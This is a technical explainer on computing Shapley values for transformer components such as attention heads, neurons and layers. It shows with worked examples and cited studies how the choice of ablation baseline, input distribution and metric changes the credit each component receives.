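# How ablation baselines and output metrics define Shapley values for model components

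## How Shapley values assign credit to parts of a network

The Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley published in 1953, is a method from cooperative game theory for dividing the proceeds of a joint effort among its participants. Economists use it to divide costs and profits, and machine-learning researchers use it to explain the behaviour of trained models. Most of the machine-learning work divides a prediction among the model's inputs, such as a patient's age or the words of a sentence, but some divides a neural network's behaviour among its internal parts.

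Shapley values are useful when two parts of a network do the same job. Suppose the network answers a question correctly as long as at least one of the two is working. Switching off either one alone changes nothing, so a test that removes one part at a time gives both a score of zero, even though the network fails when both are off. The Shapley value gives each part half the credit. But calculating it requires the network's performance with both parts switched off, and researchers use "switched off" to mean several different things.

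### The parts that can be players

Game theorists call the participants players. In a network, a player can be any component, meaning any part whose output a researcher can isolate and overwrite.

Most of today's language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, each containing two blocks. The attention block moves information between positions in the text using several attention heads that work in parallel. Each head computes how much to take from every earlier token and carries over a transformed copy. The other block, the MLP (multilayer perceptron) layer, treats each position separately. It computes a few thousand intermediate numbers, one per neuron, and combines them into an output vector. GPT-2 small, an OpenAI model from 2019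 and a standard test case, has 12 layers, each with 12 heads and 3,072 neurons, for a total of 144 heads and 36,864 neurons.

Each of the two blocks adds its output to the vector it receives instead of overwriting it, and the running total is called the residual stream. *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024) points out that because all components read from and write to this stream, changing one component's output can give later components inputs unlike those they received in training. After the last layer, a final step converts the stream into a raw score for each possible next token.

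Researchers have picked players at very different scales. Dixit, Fakhar and colleagues (2025), in *Who Does What in Deep Learning?*, scored the neurons of a small digit classifier, the 1,987 filters of an image generator, and the 256 "experts" of the language model Mixtral 8x7B (alternative MLP blocks among which the model routes each token). Removing one expert in Mixtral's first layer cut average accuracy, originally 87.8%, by 16%, while removing all the other experts in that layer made no significant difference. Sun, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Shapley Value-based Non-Uniform Pruning of Large Language Models*, took whole layers as players. At a finer scale, *Circuit Fingerprints* (2026) divides the importance of a single attention head among the three channels through which the head receives its input.

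### The formula

Let $N$ be the set of all $n$ players. A coalition $S$ is the subset left working, and the characteristic function $v$ gives every coalition a number $v(S)$. To find the share of player $i$, add the players one at a time in some order and note how much $v$ changes when $i$ joins. The Shapley value is the average of that change over all $n!$ orders:

$$\phi_i = \frac{1}{n!}\sum_{\pi}\Big[v(P_i^{\pi}\cup\{i\}) - v(P_i^{\pi})\Big]$$

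Here $\pi$ runs over the orders, and $P_i^{\pi}$ is the set of players that come before $i$ in order $\pi$.

Rozemberczki, Watson and colleagues (2022), in *The Shapley Value in Machine Learning*, work through a game with three players. The empty coalition is worth 0. Alone, players 1, 2 and 3 are worth 7, 11 and 14, respectively. Together, players 1 and 2 are worth 18, players 1 and 3 21, players 2 and 3 23, and all three 25.

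| Order of joining | 1, 2, 3 | 1, 3, 2 | 2, 1, 3 | 2, 3, 1 | 3, 1, 2 | 3, 2, 1 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Player 1 adds | 7 | 7 | 7 | 2 | 7 | 2 | 5.33 |
| Player 2 adds | 11 | 4 | 11 | 11 | 4 | 9 | 8.33 |
| Player 3 adds | 7 | 14 | 7 | 12 | 14 | 14 | 11.33 |

Player 1 adds 7 when it joins early but only 2 when it joins last, because the other two players have already produced most of the possible gain. The three players' average contributions sum to 25.

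What a player adds depends on who is already present and not on the sequence in which they arrived, so one can group the orders by the set $S$ that precedes $i$. This gives the coalition form:

$$\phi_i = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{S\,\not\ni\, i} \frac{v(S\cup\{i\}) - v(S)}{\binom{n-1}{|S|}}$$

The sum runs over all coalitions $S$ that leave out $i$, and $\binom{n-1}{|S|}$ is the number of such coalitions with as many members as $S$. Each coalition's weight is therefore 1 divided by $n\binom{n-1}{|S|}$. This is the proportion of all orders in which the members of $S$ come first, then $i$, then everyone else, as the derivation in *Compositional RL* (2026) explains. For player 1 above, the empty coalition has weight 1/3, each coalition of one other player has weight 1/6, and the coalition of both has weight 1/3. The weighted sum is 7/3 + 7/6 + 7/6 + 2/3, or about 5.33, as before.

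A Shapley value gives the same total weight to every coalition size from zero to $n-1$. If the 144 heads of GPT-2 small are the players, then on average about 72 of the other heads are missing when a given head is scored, whereas an ordinary ablation test removes one component from an otherwise intact network. Almost every term of a Shapley value therefore depends on the researcher's rule for missing components, usually applied to many components at once.

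This averaging would be unnecessary if components acted independently. *All for 1-Bit* (2026), a paper on compressing language models, notes that if a layer's contribution were the same in every coalition, its Shapley value would equal the effect of altering that layer alone. In practice, changing one layer alters what the later layers receive, and they may amplify the error, suppress it or compensate for it. Accounting for these interactions requires considering many coalitions, and the number of coalitions doubles with each added player. Sun and colleagues count 4,294,967,296 for the 32 layers of the language model LLaMA-7B. For larger games, researchers usually estimate the values from a random sample of orders.

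### The axioms

The usual argument for the Shapley value over other ways of sharing credit is a uniqueness theorem. Shapley showed that his formula is the only one that satisfies four requirements:

- Efficiency: the shares add up to the difference between what all the players achieve together and what the empty coalition achieves.
- Symmetry: two players who add the same amount to every coalition that contains neither of them receive equal shares.
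- Null player: a player who never changes the value of any coalition receives zero.
- Additivity: if two games have the same players and someone adds their values together, each player's share in the combined game is the sum of its shares in the two.

Additivity has a practical use here. A network's average score over a thousand prompts is a sum of a thousand small games, scaled down, so the Shapley values for the whole set are the averages of the values for the individual prompts. (This assumes that the replacement values for missing components stay the same when the set of prompts changes.)

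### From a network to a game

None of the above mentions networks. The link is the characteristic function, which for network components takes this form:

$$v(S) = \mathbb{E}_{x\sim D}\Big[\,m\big(M_S(x),\,x\big)\Big]$$

$M_S(x)$ is the network's output on input $x$ when a baseline replaces the output of every component outside $S$. The components in $S$ run as usual on the resulting residual stream, and the weights stay fixed. The metric $m$ turns the network's output into a number, and $\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D}$ is the average over inputs drawn from a distribution $D$. If the baseline is random, the average also covers its draws.

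Computing this expression requires four choices: the list of players, the replacement value, the distribution of inputs, and the metric. Parts that are not on the list of players, typically the step that turns tokens into vectors and the final step that produces scores, stay on in every coalition and receive no credit. The inputs might be general text or a few hundred prompts built around one task. They often affect the replacement value too, since some baselines are computed from a set of inputs. The metric might be accuracy, or the loss with its sign reversed so that higher means better.

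In *Explaining by Removing*, Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020) use a similar scheme to describe 26 existing methods that explain a model's predictions by its input features. Each method is defined by three choices: how it removes a feature, which behaviour of the model it measures, and how it summarises the results. The Shapley value is one of several possible summaries. The three choices are independent, so two papers that both report Shapley values may differ in both how they remove features and which behaviour they measure.

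For the replacement value, four rules are common:

- Zero ablation replaces a component's output with a vector of zeros.
- Mean ablation replaces it with the component's average output over a stated set of inputs.
- Resample ablation replaces it with the component's output on another input, drawn independently of the present one.
- Counterfactual ablation replaces it with the component's output on a prompt built to match the present one except in the information under study.

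Li and Janson (2024) formally define all four in *Optimal ablation for interpretability* and note that the field has no consensus on best practice.

### Why a missing component needs a definition

Covert and colleagues illustrate a cooperative game with the profit that a particular group of employees makes by working together. If one of them stays home, the firm can still record that day's profit, so the value of a smaller coalition is an observable fact, at least in principle.

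A trained network does not define its output when a head is missing. Its later layers take a fixed-length vector from the residual stream, and that vector is a sum that includes every head's contribution. Removing a head therefore means replacing its output with some other value, which the later layers process like any other output, even if it is a vector of zeros. Covert and colleagues describe the same difficulty for input features. Most models need a full set of features to produce a prediction, so a researcher must first extend the model to a new function that also accepts subsets. The extension has to agree with the original model when every feature is present, but this requirement does not constrain its behaviour on smaller subsets.

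Training a new network for every coalition would be closer to running the firm with fewer staff, and some early work on input features did this. For network components, it takes far too much computation, and Ghorbani and Zou (2020) note in *Neuron Shapley* that this is true even of brief retraining. Retraining would also measure something different. In *TopoSHAP*, Papillon and Miolane (2026) score the modules of one frozen network and point out that their values do not establish which modules a separately trained network would need. If two modules carry equally useful information, a network may have learned to rely on only one of them.

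Researchers therefore keep the weights and choose a convention for handling absent components. *Pruning as a Cooperative Game* (2026) retains only the layers in $S$ and measures how well the shortened model predicts text. Since a layer adds its output to the stream, skipping it is equivalent to zero-ablating its output. In *All for 1-Bit*, the layers outside $S$ remain in place but shrink to a smaller internal dimension. In *Circuit Fingerprints*, an absent channel carries information from a contrasting prompt. Each convention defines a valid cooperative game with its own Shapley values, and there is no reason to expect the three sets of values to match for the same network.

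### Why the axioms do not select a baseline

The four axioms govern how the shares are calculated from $v$. Shapley values satisfy them for every $v$, even one built from an absurd baseline, so neither the axioms nor the uniqueness theorem can justify or rule out zero ablation.

Sundararajan and Najmi (2019), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, made this argument about input features. They list several published methods that apply Shapley's formula to different characteristic functions, and conclude that the methods give "very different results, rendering the uniqueness result meaningless". This is strongly worded, since the theorem remains true for each $v$, but it is a fair complaint about how people had been using the theorem. Hill, Hill and colleagues (2025), in *OrdShap*, observe that the characteristic functions in this literature differ mainly in their ablation mechanism.

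In one of Sundararajan and Najmi's examples, a model takes two inputs, $x$ and $y$, and computes $y^2$, ignoring $x$. Nearly all the data are evenly split between $(1,1)$ and $(1,2)$, with a very rare case at $(5,5)$. The task is to explain the output of 25 for the rare case. One popular approach handles a missing input by averaging the model's output over all the data that match the inputs still present. With both inputs missing, the average is about 2.5. Once either input is known to be 5, only the rare case matches, and the value rises to 25. Since the two inputs have the same effect on the value, symmetry gives each half of the increase, about 11.25. Another approach replaces a missing input with a fixed baseline value, say 1 for both. Then $x$ never changes the value and gets zero, while $y$ gets all 24. Both answers satisfy all four axioms, because under averaging $x$ does change the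 value and so is not a null player, even though the model never uses it.

Which components count as null players depends on the ablation baseline. For example, a head might write the same nonzero vector to the residual stream on every input. Under mean, resample or counterfactual ablation, the replacement equals the original, so the head is a null player and its Shapley value is exactly zero. Zero ablation removes the vector, and if later layers depend on it, the head may receive a large Shapley value. The null-player axiom holds in each case.

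Stronger axioms narrow the choice of $v$ but do not settle it. Sundararajan and Najmi restate the requirements as conditions on the model itself instead of on $v$, add two more, and prove that only replacement by a fixed baseline satisfies them all. But their theorem holds for any baseline, and they concede that in some situations no single baseline is compelling. Covert and colleagues argue for averaging over matching data, as in the example above, because it is the only removal rule consistent with the laws of probability. That argument comes from outside game theory, and it works poorly for components. The vectors for the input tokens normally stay on in every coalition, and they fully determine what each head would have written in the intact network. Averaging over matching cases would therefore restore a removed head's original output, so no head would ever be missing.

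### What the values add up to

For a network, the efficiency axiom reads

$$\sum_{i\in N}\phi_i = v(N) - v(\emptyset)$$

where $v(N)$ is the score of the intact network and $v(\emptyset)$ the score with every player ablated. The fully ablated network, however strangely it behaves, is thus the reference point for all credit. Textbook definitions hide this by requiring $v(\emptyset)=0$. Papillon and Miolane meet the requirement by measuring the accuracy of their network with all its modules masked and subtracting that number from every coalition's accuracy. The subtraction is harmless, since only differences in $v$ enter the formula.

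Sun and colleagues instead assume that $v(\emptyset)$ is zero, reasoning that a language model with no layers cannot function normally. The empty coalition has weight $1/n$ in every player's share, so a wrong assumption shifts all the shares by the same amount, the true $v(\emptyset)$ divided by $n$. The assumption hardly matters with their main metric, the reciprocal of perplexity (a measure of how poorly a model predicts text). Intact LLaMA-7B has a perplexity of 5.68 and hence a value of 0.176, while a model that guessed evenly among 32,000 tokens would score 0.00003. The assumption can matter a lot with accuracy, which they use to illustrate the method. If a model with 32 layers answers two-choice questions with 80% accuracy and the fully ablated model guesses at 50%, the true total to divide is 0.30, or about 0.009 per layer. Assuming zero adds about 0.016 to each layer's share, which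 is more than the average layer's true share, but it doesn't change the ranking of the layers.

Changing the baseline can change how the components rank by Shapley value. The intact network contains no replacements, so $v(N)$ is the same for every baseline, but the other $2^n-1$ values can all change by different amounts.

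## One small model worked through under each removal rule

A model with three components is small enough to score by hand. Each of its inputs has a correct answer, $s$, which is +1 for half the inputs and −1 for the other half. An input contains two separate cues to the answer, and normally the two agree. Component A ignores the input and always outputs 3. Component B reads the first cue and outputs $s$. Component C reads the second cue and outputs $2s$. The model then computes

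$$\text{score} = A \times B + C$$

The model assigns a raw number, called a logit, to each possible answer. The score is the logit for +1 minus the logit for −1, so a positive score favours +1. The metric is the logit difference, which is the logit for the correct answer minus the logit for the wrong one, and here it equals $s$ times the score. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, trust this metric more than the alternatives, partly because components that raise both logits equally don't affect it. For the intact model, the logit difference is $s(3s + 2s) = 5s^2$, which is 5 for every input.

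A carries no information about the answer, but the model depends on it because A triples the effect of B. Real networks contain similar products. For example, an attention head multiplies the information it copies by its attention weights.

### Zero ablation

Under zero ablation, every component outside the coalition outputs 0.

| Components working | Score | $v(S)$ |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0 × 0 + 0 | 0 |
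| A | 3 × 0 + 0 | 0 |
| B | 0 × $s$ + 0 | 0 |
| C | 0 × 0 + 2$s$ | 2 |
| A, B | 3 × $s$ + 0 | 3 |
| A, C | 3 × 0 + 2$s$ | 2 |
| B, C | 0 × $s$ + 2$s$ | 2 |
| A, B, C | 3 × $s$ + 2$s$ | 5 |

For A, the coalition formula gives

$$\phi_A = \tfrac13(0-0) + \tfrac16(3-0) + \tfrac16(2-2) + \tfrac13(5-2) = 1.5$$

The calculation for B has the same four differences, so B also gets 1.5. C adds 2 to every coalition, so it gets 2. The values sum to 5, which is $v(N) - v(\emptyset) = 5 - 0$.

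Ren, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *Can We Faithfully Represent Absence States to Compute Shapley Values*, use a result of the economist John Harsanyi that gives the same numbers more quickly. The Shapley value takes each effect that appears only when a particular group of players is complete, and splits it equally among the members of that group. In this game C produces 2 by itself, and A and B produce 3 together but nothing separately, so C's Shapley value is 2 and A and B get 1.5 each.

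These values measure how much each component adds to a model whose other parts may be silent. An ordinary ablation test, which removes one component from the intact model, gives a different ranking. Removing A or B alone lowers the score by 3 and removing C alone lowers it by 2, so the test ranks C last, while the Shapley value ranks it first. The three losses sum to 8, more than the model's whole score, because the test counts the joint effect of A and B in full for each of them. Adding a single component to the silent model misses this joint effect, because A and B each add nothing alone. Heimersheim and Nanda describe the same asymmetry for any circuit that needs two components at once, where breaking either one has an effect but repairing only one does not.

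The Shapley values under zero ablation also depend on how the model is written down. Suppose an engineer moves the 3 out of component A and into the multiplication step, so that the score is $(A + 3) \times B + C$ and A always outputs 0. The model's score stays the same on every input, but zero-ablating A now changes nothing, and the Shapley values become 0 for A, 3 for B and 2 for C.

Chen, Covert and colleagues give a similar example for input features in *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (2022). A linear model makes a prediction about a man from his height, weight and gender. With a baseline of zero for every feature, his gender gets a Shapley value of 0 if men are coded as 0 and −10 if men are coded as 1, although the two models are equivalent. With the average person as the baseline, the value is the same under either coding.

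### Mean ablation

The average outputs over all inputs are 3 for A, 0 for B and 0 for C. Replacing A's output with its average leaves it at 3, so B's output is multiplied by 3 in every coalition. B therefore adds 3 whenever it joins, with or without A, and C adds 2. The Shapley values are 0 for A, 3 for B and 2 for C. They again sum to 5 because the fully ablated model scores 3 × 0 + 0 = 0.

B and C have changed places, and A now gets no credit. The Shapley values now measure how much each component's variation from input to input contributes to the model's correct answers, and A doesn't vary. The joint effect of A and B is credited to B alone, because A's output is always present. A's zero doesn't mean it can be safely deleted, since setting its output to 0 would lose 3 of the 5 points.

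A component that varies a little can also lose credit this way. In *The Explanation Game*, Merrick and Taly (2019) describe a model that recommends hiring an applicant to a moving company only if the applicant is male and a good lifter. In their data, 90% of applicants are male and 50% are good lifters. The model treats its two inputs alike, and the applicant whose result they explain has both attributes. When they replace missing inputs with those of applicants drawn from the data, being male gets 0.05 and being a good lifter gets 0.45. Most of the replacement applicants are also male, so replacing the first attribute seldom changes it. When they draw replacements uniformly from the four possible combinations of attributes, each attribute gets 0.375.

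It is debatable whether A should get a value of zero. Heimersheim and Nanda consider mean ablation slightly more principled than zero ablation because nothing special happens when an activation is zero. Ren and colleagues, writing about input features, propose choosing the baseline that removes every joint effect involving a missing feature without creating new effects. For the product $A \times B$, this criterion favors zero ablation, since that baseline is zero for both factors. In the rewritten model, which has a factor of $A + 3$, the baseline for A would be −3. Unlike plain zero ablation, the criterion therefore gives A the same value, 1.5, in both versions of the model.

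The same paper gives an example of how much a product's Shapley values can depend on the baselines. The function is $w(x_p - 2)(x_q - 3)$, evaluated at $x_p = 3$ and $x_q = 4$, where it equals $w$. Baselines of 2 and 3 make both factors zero, and each input gets $0.5w$. With baselines of 1 and 1, the function starts at $2w$, goes to $-2w$ if $x_p$ changes first or $-w$ if $x_q$ does, and ends at $w$. Averaging the two orders gives $-w$ to $x_p$ and 0 to $x_q$. Ren and colleagues call the first result correct and the second incorrect. That is reasonable if the aim is to switch the product off, but mean ablation is intended to remove what varies and keep the rest.

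### Resample ablation

Resample ablation replaces an ablated component's output with its output on a second, randomly drawn input. In half the draws, the second input has the same answer as the first, so the replacements equal the originals and every coalition scores 5. In the other half, the second input has the opposite answer, so an ablated B outputs $-s$ and an ablated C outputs $-2s$.

| Components working | Mean ablation | Second input has the same answer | Second input has the opposite answer | Resample average |
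|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 5 | −5 | 0 |
| A | 0 | 5 | −5 | 0 |
| B | 3 | 5 | 1 | 3 |
| C | 2 | 5 | −1 | 2 |
| A, B | 3 | 5 | 1 | 3 |
| A, C | 2 | 5 | −1 | 2 |
| B, C | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| A, B, C | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

The averages match mean ablation for all eight coalitions, so the Shapley values are again 0 for A, 3 for B and 2 for C, which sum to 5 − 0. Each value measures how much a component contributes, on average, to the model's advantage over a model given the internal outputs from an unrelated input.

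The match occurs because the logit difference is linear in each replacement. If only B is missing and $b$ is its replacement, the logit difference is $s(3b + 2s) = 3sb + 2$, so its average over several values of $b$ equals its value at their average. The same holds for the replacement of C. Sundararajan and Najmi note the corresponding result for input features, that if the model is linear and the features are independent, a baseline of average values gives the same Shapley values as random baselines. The match would not hold if this model were scored by accuracy or loss, because neither is linear in the replacement.

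It can also fail for the logit difference if the model multiplies two outputs that both vary. In one of Sundararajan and Najmi's examples, a model multiplies two features that are either both 0 or both 1, with equal probability. The output to explain is 1, when both features are 1. With both features missing, the average output is 0.5 if their replacements come from the same random case and 0.25 if they come from separate cases. Setting both features to their average of 0.5 also gives 0.25. The total to divide between the features is therefore 0.5 when the replacements come from the same case and 0.75 under the other two rules.

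*Causal scrubbing* (2022), Redwood Research's method for testing explanations of a network, involves the same choice for internal components. According to its appendix, shared and separate draws are both reasonable experiments but test subtly different hypotheses. The choice doesn't affect the averages in the three-component model because A, the only component whose output multiplies another's, is constant.

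An average can also hide large differences between replacement inputs. Merrick and Taly prove that Shapley values computed with random replacement inputs are the averages of the values computed with each replacement input separately. For the small model, a replacement input with the same answer as the original gives all three components 0, while one with the opposite answer gives A 0, B 6 and C 4. Averaging the two gives A 0, B 3 and C 2.

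In one real example, a model predicts 210 bicycle rentals for a certain hour. Averaging over comparisons with the whole data set attributes about 3 of those rentals to the hour of day and 47 to the temperature. Yet in more than 60% of the individual comparisons, the hour has the largest effect of any feature, sometimes positive and sometimes negative.

### Two counterfactual prompts

The first counterfactual prompt reverses both cues, so its correct answer is $-s$. Every coalition then has the value in the table's column for the opposite answer. B raises the logit difference by 6 whenever it joins (from −5 to 1, or from −1 to 5), and C raises it by 4. The Shapley values are 0 for A, 6 for B and 4 for C. Their sum must equal $v(N) - v(\emptyset)$, which is now 5 − (−5) = 10.

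The ranking is the same as under mean ablation, but B and C get twice the credit. With its components mean-ablated, the model favored neither answer. Here, the ablated model favors the wrong answer as strongly as the intact model favors the right one, so the Shapley values measure how much each component contributes to switching the model from the wrong answer to the right one.

Li and Janson call an ablation total if the replacement is statistically independent of the current input, and partial if it may depend on that input. Zero, mean and resample ablation are total. Counterfactual ablation is partial because its replacement for B is always $-s$, which depends completely on the input.

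They also separate deletion, which loses information about the input, from spoofing, which inserts misleading information. Replacing B with 0 in the otherwise intact model lowers the logit difference from 5 to 2, because the information from the first cue is gone. Replacing it with $-s$ lowers the logit difference by another 3, to −1, because B now supports the wrong answer. Half of B's credit of 6 therefore comes from spoofing. Including that half is fine if the researcher wants to know what switches the answer, but it would exaggerate the effect of deletion alone.

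*Circuit Fingerprints* also uses a three-player game and takes its replacements from a contrasting prompt. The players are an attention head's input channels: the query (what the head searches for from the current position), the key (what the query is compared with at each earlier position) and the value (what the head copies from positions that match). The metric is how far the head's output points in the direction that separates the two answers. In a task of completing a sentence with the right name, the query received most of the credit in heads that write the name to the output, while the key received most of it in heads that route information to those heads.

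If the counterfactual prompt reverses only the first cue, B's replacement is still $-s$, but C's replacement is $2s$, the same as its original output, because C's cue has not changed. The logit difference is $3 + 2 = 5$ in the four coalitions that contain B and $-3 + 2 = -1$ in the four that don't. The Shapley values are 0 for A, 6 for B and 0 for C, which sum to 5 − (−1) = 6.

This prompt tests which components respond to the first cue, and C reads only the second. Heimersheim and Nanda make the same point with two prompts that ask which country Angela Merkel leads and which Joe Biden leads. Exchanging internal outputs between them will find components that distinguish the two politicians, but not components that would do the same work for either, such as any that recognise a political leader or establish that the answer should be a country. Likewise, C can do useful work and still have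 a value of zero. It adds 2 to the logit difference in all eight coalitions, including the empty one, where the logit difference is −1 and would be −3 without C's contribution.

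## Replacing outputs with zero

Zero-ablating an attention head requires choosing which vector to set to zero, because the head's result goes through one more step before it reaches the residual stream.

### Where to cut an attention head

At each position, a head computes a weighted average of value vectors from the positions it attends to. In GPT-2 small, the average for head $h$ is a vector $z_h$ of 64 numbers. The attention block joins the vectors from its 12 heads end to end into one vector of 768 numbers, multiplies it by the output projection matrix $W_O$, adds a bias $b_O$ (a fixed vector learned in training), and adds the result to the residual stream.

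Each head has its own 64 rows of the matrix, $W_O^h$, so the block's output is

$$\sum_{h=1}^{12} z_h W_O^h + b_O$$

Head $h$ contributes $a_h = z_h W_O^h$ to the residual stream. Setting $z_h$ to zero before the multiplication removes this vector and leaves the contributions of the block's other heads and the bias unchanged. Later components run on a stream that lacks $a_h$, so their outputs may change.

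Zeroing a number after the projection gives a different result from zeroing it before. Suppose a block has two heads that each produce one number, 3 for head 1 and 1 for head 2. Head 1's row of the projection is (1, 1) and head 2's is (1, −1), so the heads contribute (3, 3) and (1, −1), which sum to the block's output, (4, 2). Removing head 1 should leave (1, −1), but zeroing the first number of the block's output leaves (0, 2). This keeps the second number of head 1's contribution and removes the first number of head 2's.

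Huang (2026), in *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, found this mistake in existing code and measured its effect on GPT-2 small. Each prompt contained four random words, a full stop and the first three words again, so the correct next word was the fourth. Huang ablated each of the 144 heads in turn, once with the correct cut and once with the mistaken one, and recorded how far the log-probability of the correct word fell. The two sets of effects were almost uncorrelated (r = 0.057), and their top fives shared no heads. On DistilGPT2, a smaller model, the correlation was 0.001 and the top fives again had no overlap. Noise in the correct measurements can't explain the disagreement, because those measurements ranked the heads almost identically on two halves of the examples (a rank correlation of 0.974).

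Huang removed one head at a time, but the same mistake could go unnoticed in a Shapley calculation. The mistaken cut still defines a valid game, but its players are slices of the block's output instead of heads. When every player is ablated, the attention blocks contribute nothing under the mistaken cut and only their biases under the correct one. The two games have the same $v(N)$ and almost the same fully ablated network, so checking that the Shapley values add up to the right total would not reveal the error. Huang's code tests the cut more directly, confirming that it zeroes the chosen head's 64 inputs to the projection and leaves all the others unchanged.

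### How layer normalization rescales the rest

Even with the correct cut, the other components' contributions don't reach later layers at their original strength. Transformers use layer normalization, which subtracts the mean of a vector's entries, divides by their standard deviation, and then applies a fixed, learned scale and shift. Removing a head's contribution usually changes the standard deviation, which changes how much the remaining contributions are scaled.

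For example, suppose the other components together write (1, −1, 1, −1) to a stream with four entries, and a head adds (2, 2, −2, −2). The sum is (3, 1, −1, −3), which has a standard deviation of 2.24. Without the head, the standard deviation is 1, so the other components' contribution enters the next step 2.24 times as strongly as it does with the head.

Now suppose the model's score is the sum of the first and third normalized entries minus the sum of the second and fourth. Before normalization, the head adds 2 − 2 − 2 + 2 = 0 to this difference. But the score is 4/2.24 = 1.79 with the head and 4 without it, so the head's marginal contribution is −2.21, all of it due to rescaling.

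GPT-2 normalizes a copy of the stream before each block, so zeroing the output removes only $a_h$ from the stream itself. BERT normalizes the stream itself after each block adds its output, and passes the rescaled version to all later layers.

### Gates that make heads into players

To turn zero ablation into a game, a researcher multiplies each head's contribution by a gate $G_h$, which is 1 if the head belongs to the coalition and 0 if it doesn't. For a model with 144 heads, a coalition is a list of 144 zeros and ones. *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?* (Michel, Levy and Neubig, 2019) used such gates to show that many heads can be removed from a trained model with little loss of performance.

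Held and Yang (2023), in *Shapley Head Pruning*, adopted these gates to find heads that harm a multilingual model. They trained XLM-R, which has 144 heads, to judge whether one English sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. They computed a separate set of Shapley values for each of 15 languages. The value of a coalition was its accuracy on 512 examples in that language, minus the accuracy with all heads off. With all heads off, no information can move between positions, so a classifier that reads its answer from the first position always gives the same answer, which would be right about a third of the time if the three answers are equally common.

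Held and Yang permanently switched off the heads with clearly negative values, between four and nine per language. Accuracy rose by an average of 1.59 percentage points, and the gain was statistically significant in 12 of the 15 languages. The largest gain was in Chinese, where accuracy rose from 73.5% to 77.2%. Removing the same number of heads at random lowered accuracy in almost every language. One head in the sixth layer had a positive value for Swahili and a strongly negative one for the other 14 languages.

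The test shows that these heads hurt performance compared with outputting zero. Held and Yang attribute this to heads specializing in patterns from some languages and adding noise in others. But setting a head's gate to zero can't distinguish a head that adds misleading information about a sentence from one that adds the same unhelpful vector to every sentence.

*Linguistically Grounded Analysis of Language Models using Shapley Head Values* (2024) applied the same gates to BERT and a related model, RoBERTa, each with 144 heads. Fekete and Bjerva trained each model to pick the grammatical sentence from a pair, and used its accuracy as the value of a coalition. Their pairs cover 67 grammatical constructions, such as agreement between subject and verb, and each construction is a separate game with the same players. They sorted the constructions into ten clusters by their Shapley values, and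 related constructions often fell into the same cluster.

They also switched off the top heads for one construction and measured accuracy on all the others. Removing just ten heads, 7% of the total, reduced accuracy considerably. They report that the damage was localized, which would be surprising if the top heads mainly supplied something every construction needs. Both studies estimate the values mostly from coalitions with at least half the heads present, because they stop working through each sampled order once fewer than half remain.

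In both papers, a gate of 0 correctly removes the head's whole contribution to the sum. One way to implement this is to multiply the head's attention weights by the mask before the head combines any value vectors, as in MindNLP, a software library that includes BERT. When the mask is 0, the weighted average is zero, and so is everything the head sends through the output projection.

A mask of zeros and ones doesn't always mean zero ablation. Penzai's *KnockOutAttentionHeads*, a tool for switching off heads, makes a masked head attend only to the token that marks the start of the text, so the head still produces an output. In a model such as GPT-2, where a position can't receive information from later ones, the start token's value vector is the same for every text. The baseline is therefore a fixed vector that is generally not zero. The choice of tool changes the game even if the list of gates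 is the same.

### The constant and varying parts of an output

Park, Jeong and Kang (2025), in *Thinking Sparks!*, divide a head's output at a given position into two parts:

$$a_h(x) = \mu_h + \delta_h(x)$$

Here $\mu_h$ is the head's average output over a set of prompts and $\delta_h(x)$ is its deviation from that average on input $x$. Zero ablation removes both the average and the deviation, while mean ablation removes only the deviation.

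The credit under zero ablation divides in the same way. Let $m(\cdot)$ be the average metric when head $h$ writes the vector in parentheses and the rest of the model runs with coalition $S$. Then

$$v(S\cup\{h\}) - v(S) = \big[m(\mu_h+\delta_h) - m(\mu_h)\big] + \big[m(\mu_h) - m(0)\big]$$

The first bracket is the effect of the head's variation, and the second is the effect of having its average output instead of zero. If a head writes the same vector on every input, the first bracket is always zero and all the head's credit comes from the second.

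That credit can be large, as it was for component A in the three-component model. A constant output can also matter when the model adds it to another output instead of multiplying the two. Suppose head K always writes 2 and head Q writes the correct answer, $s$. The answer is +1 or −1 equally often. A neuron in the next layer adds the heads' outputs, subtracts 1, and outputs the result if it is positive and 0 otherwise. The model's score is the neuron's output minus 1.

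| Heads working | Score if $s$ = +1 | Score if $s$ = −1 | Average logit difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | −1 | −1 | 0 |
| K | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Q | −1 | −1 | 0 |
| K, Q | 1 | −1 | 1 |

Each head has a Shapley value of 0.5. K carries no information about the answer, but without it the neuron never receives enough input to respond to Q.

Attention heads in GPT-2 and BERT contain a constant of this kind, because each head adds a learned bias to all its value vectors. The attention weights sum to 1, so the bias passes unchanged into the weighted average, and the head's output to the stream includes the same fixed vector at every position of every text. Moving this vector into the block's output bias $b_O$, like moving the 3 out of component A, would leave the model's answers unchanged but could change the head's Shapley value.

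A large effect under zero ablation is therefore hard to interpret without further tests. Park and colleagues zeroed groups of about five to ten heads in a small reasoning model. Zeroing the heads they had linked to reasoning lowered the model's score on one mathematics competition from 66.2 to 59.0. Zeroing heads they had linked to trivia questions lowered that score to 0, and did the same to the scores on two other mathematics tests and a science test. It seems unlikely that the model needed trivia to do mathematics, so those heads may supply something that the whole model depends on, which could be a constant, a general-purpose computation, or both. In a larger model of the same family, zeroing the heads linked to trivia changed three of the four scores by at most a few points and raised the fourth from 40 to 50.

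### Neurons that are already silent

Zero ablation can also give too little credit. Many networks use ReLU neurons, which output their input if it is positive and 0 otherwise. *Neural Response Interpretation through the Lens of Critical Pathways* (Khakzar, Baselizadeh et al., 2021) calls a neuron dead if its output is 0 on the input under study. The paper proves that a dead neuron has a Shapley value of zero when the players are the neurons of a single layer and the baseline is zero. Replacing a 0 with a 0 doesn't change the weighted sum of outputs that the next layer receives, so the neuron's marginal contribution is zero in every coalition, whatever the later layers compute.

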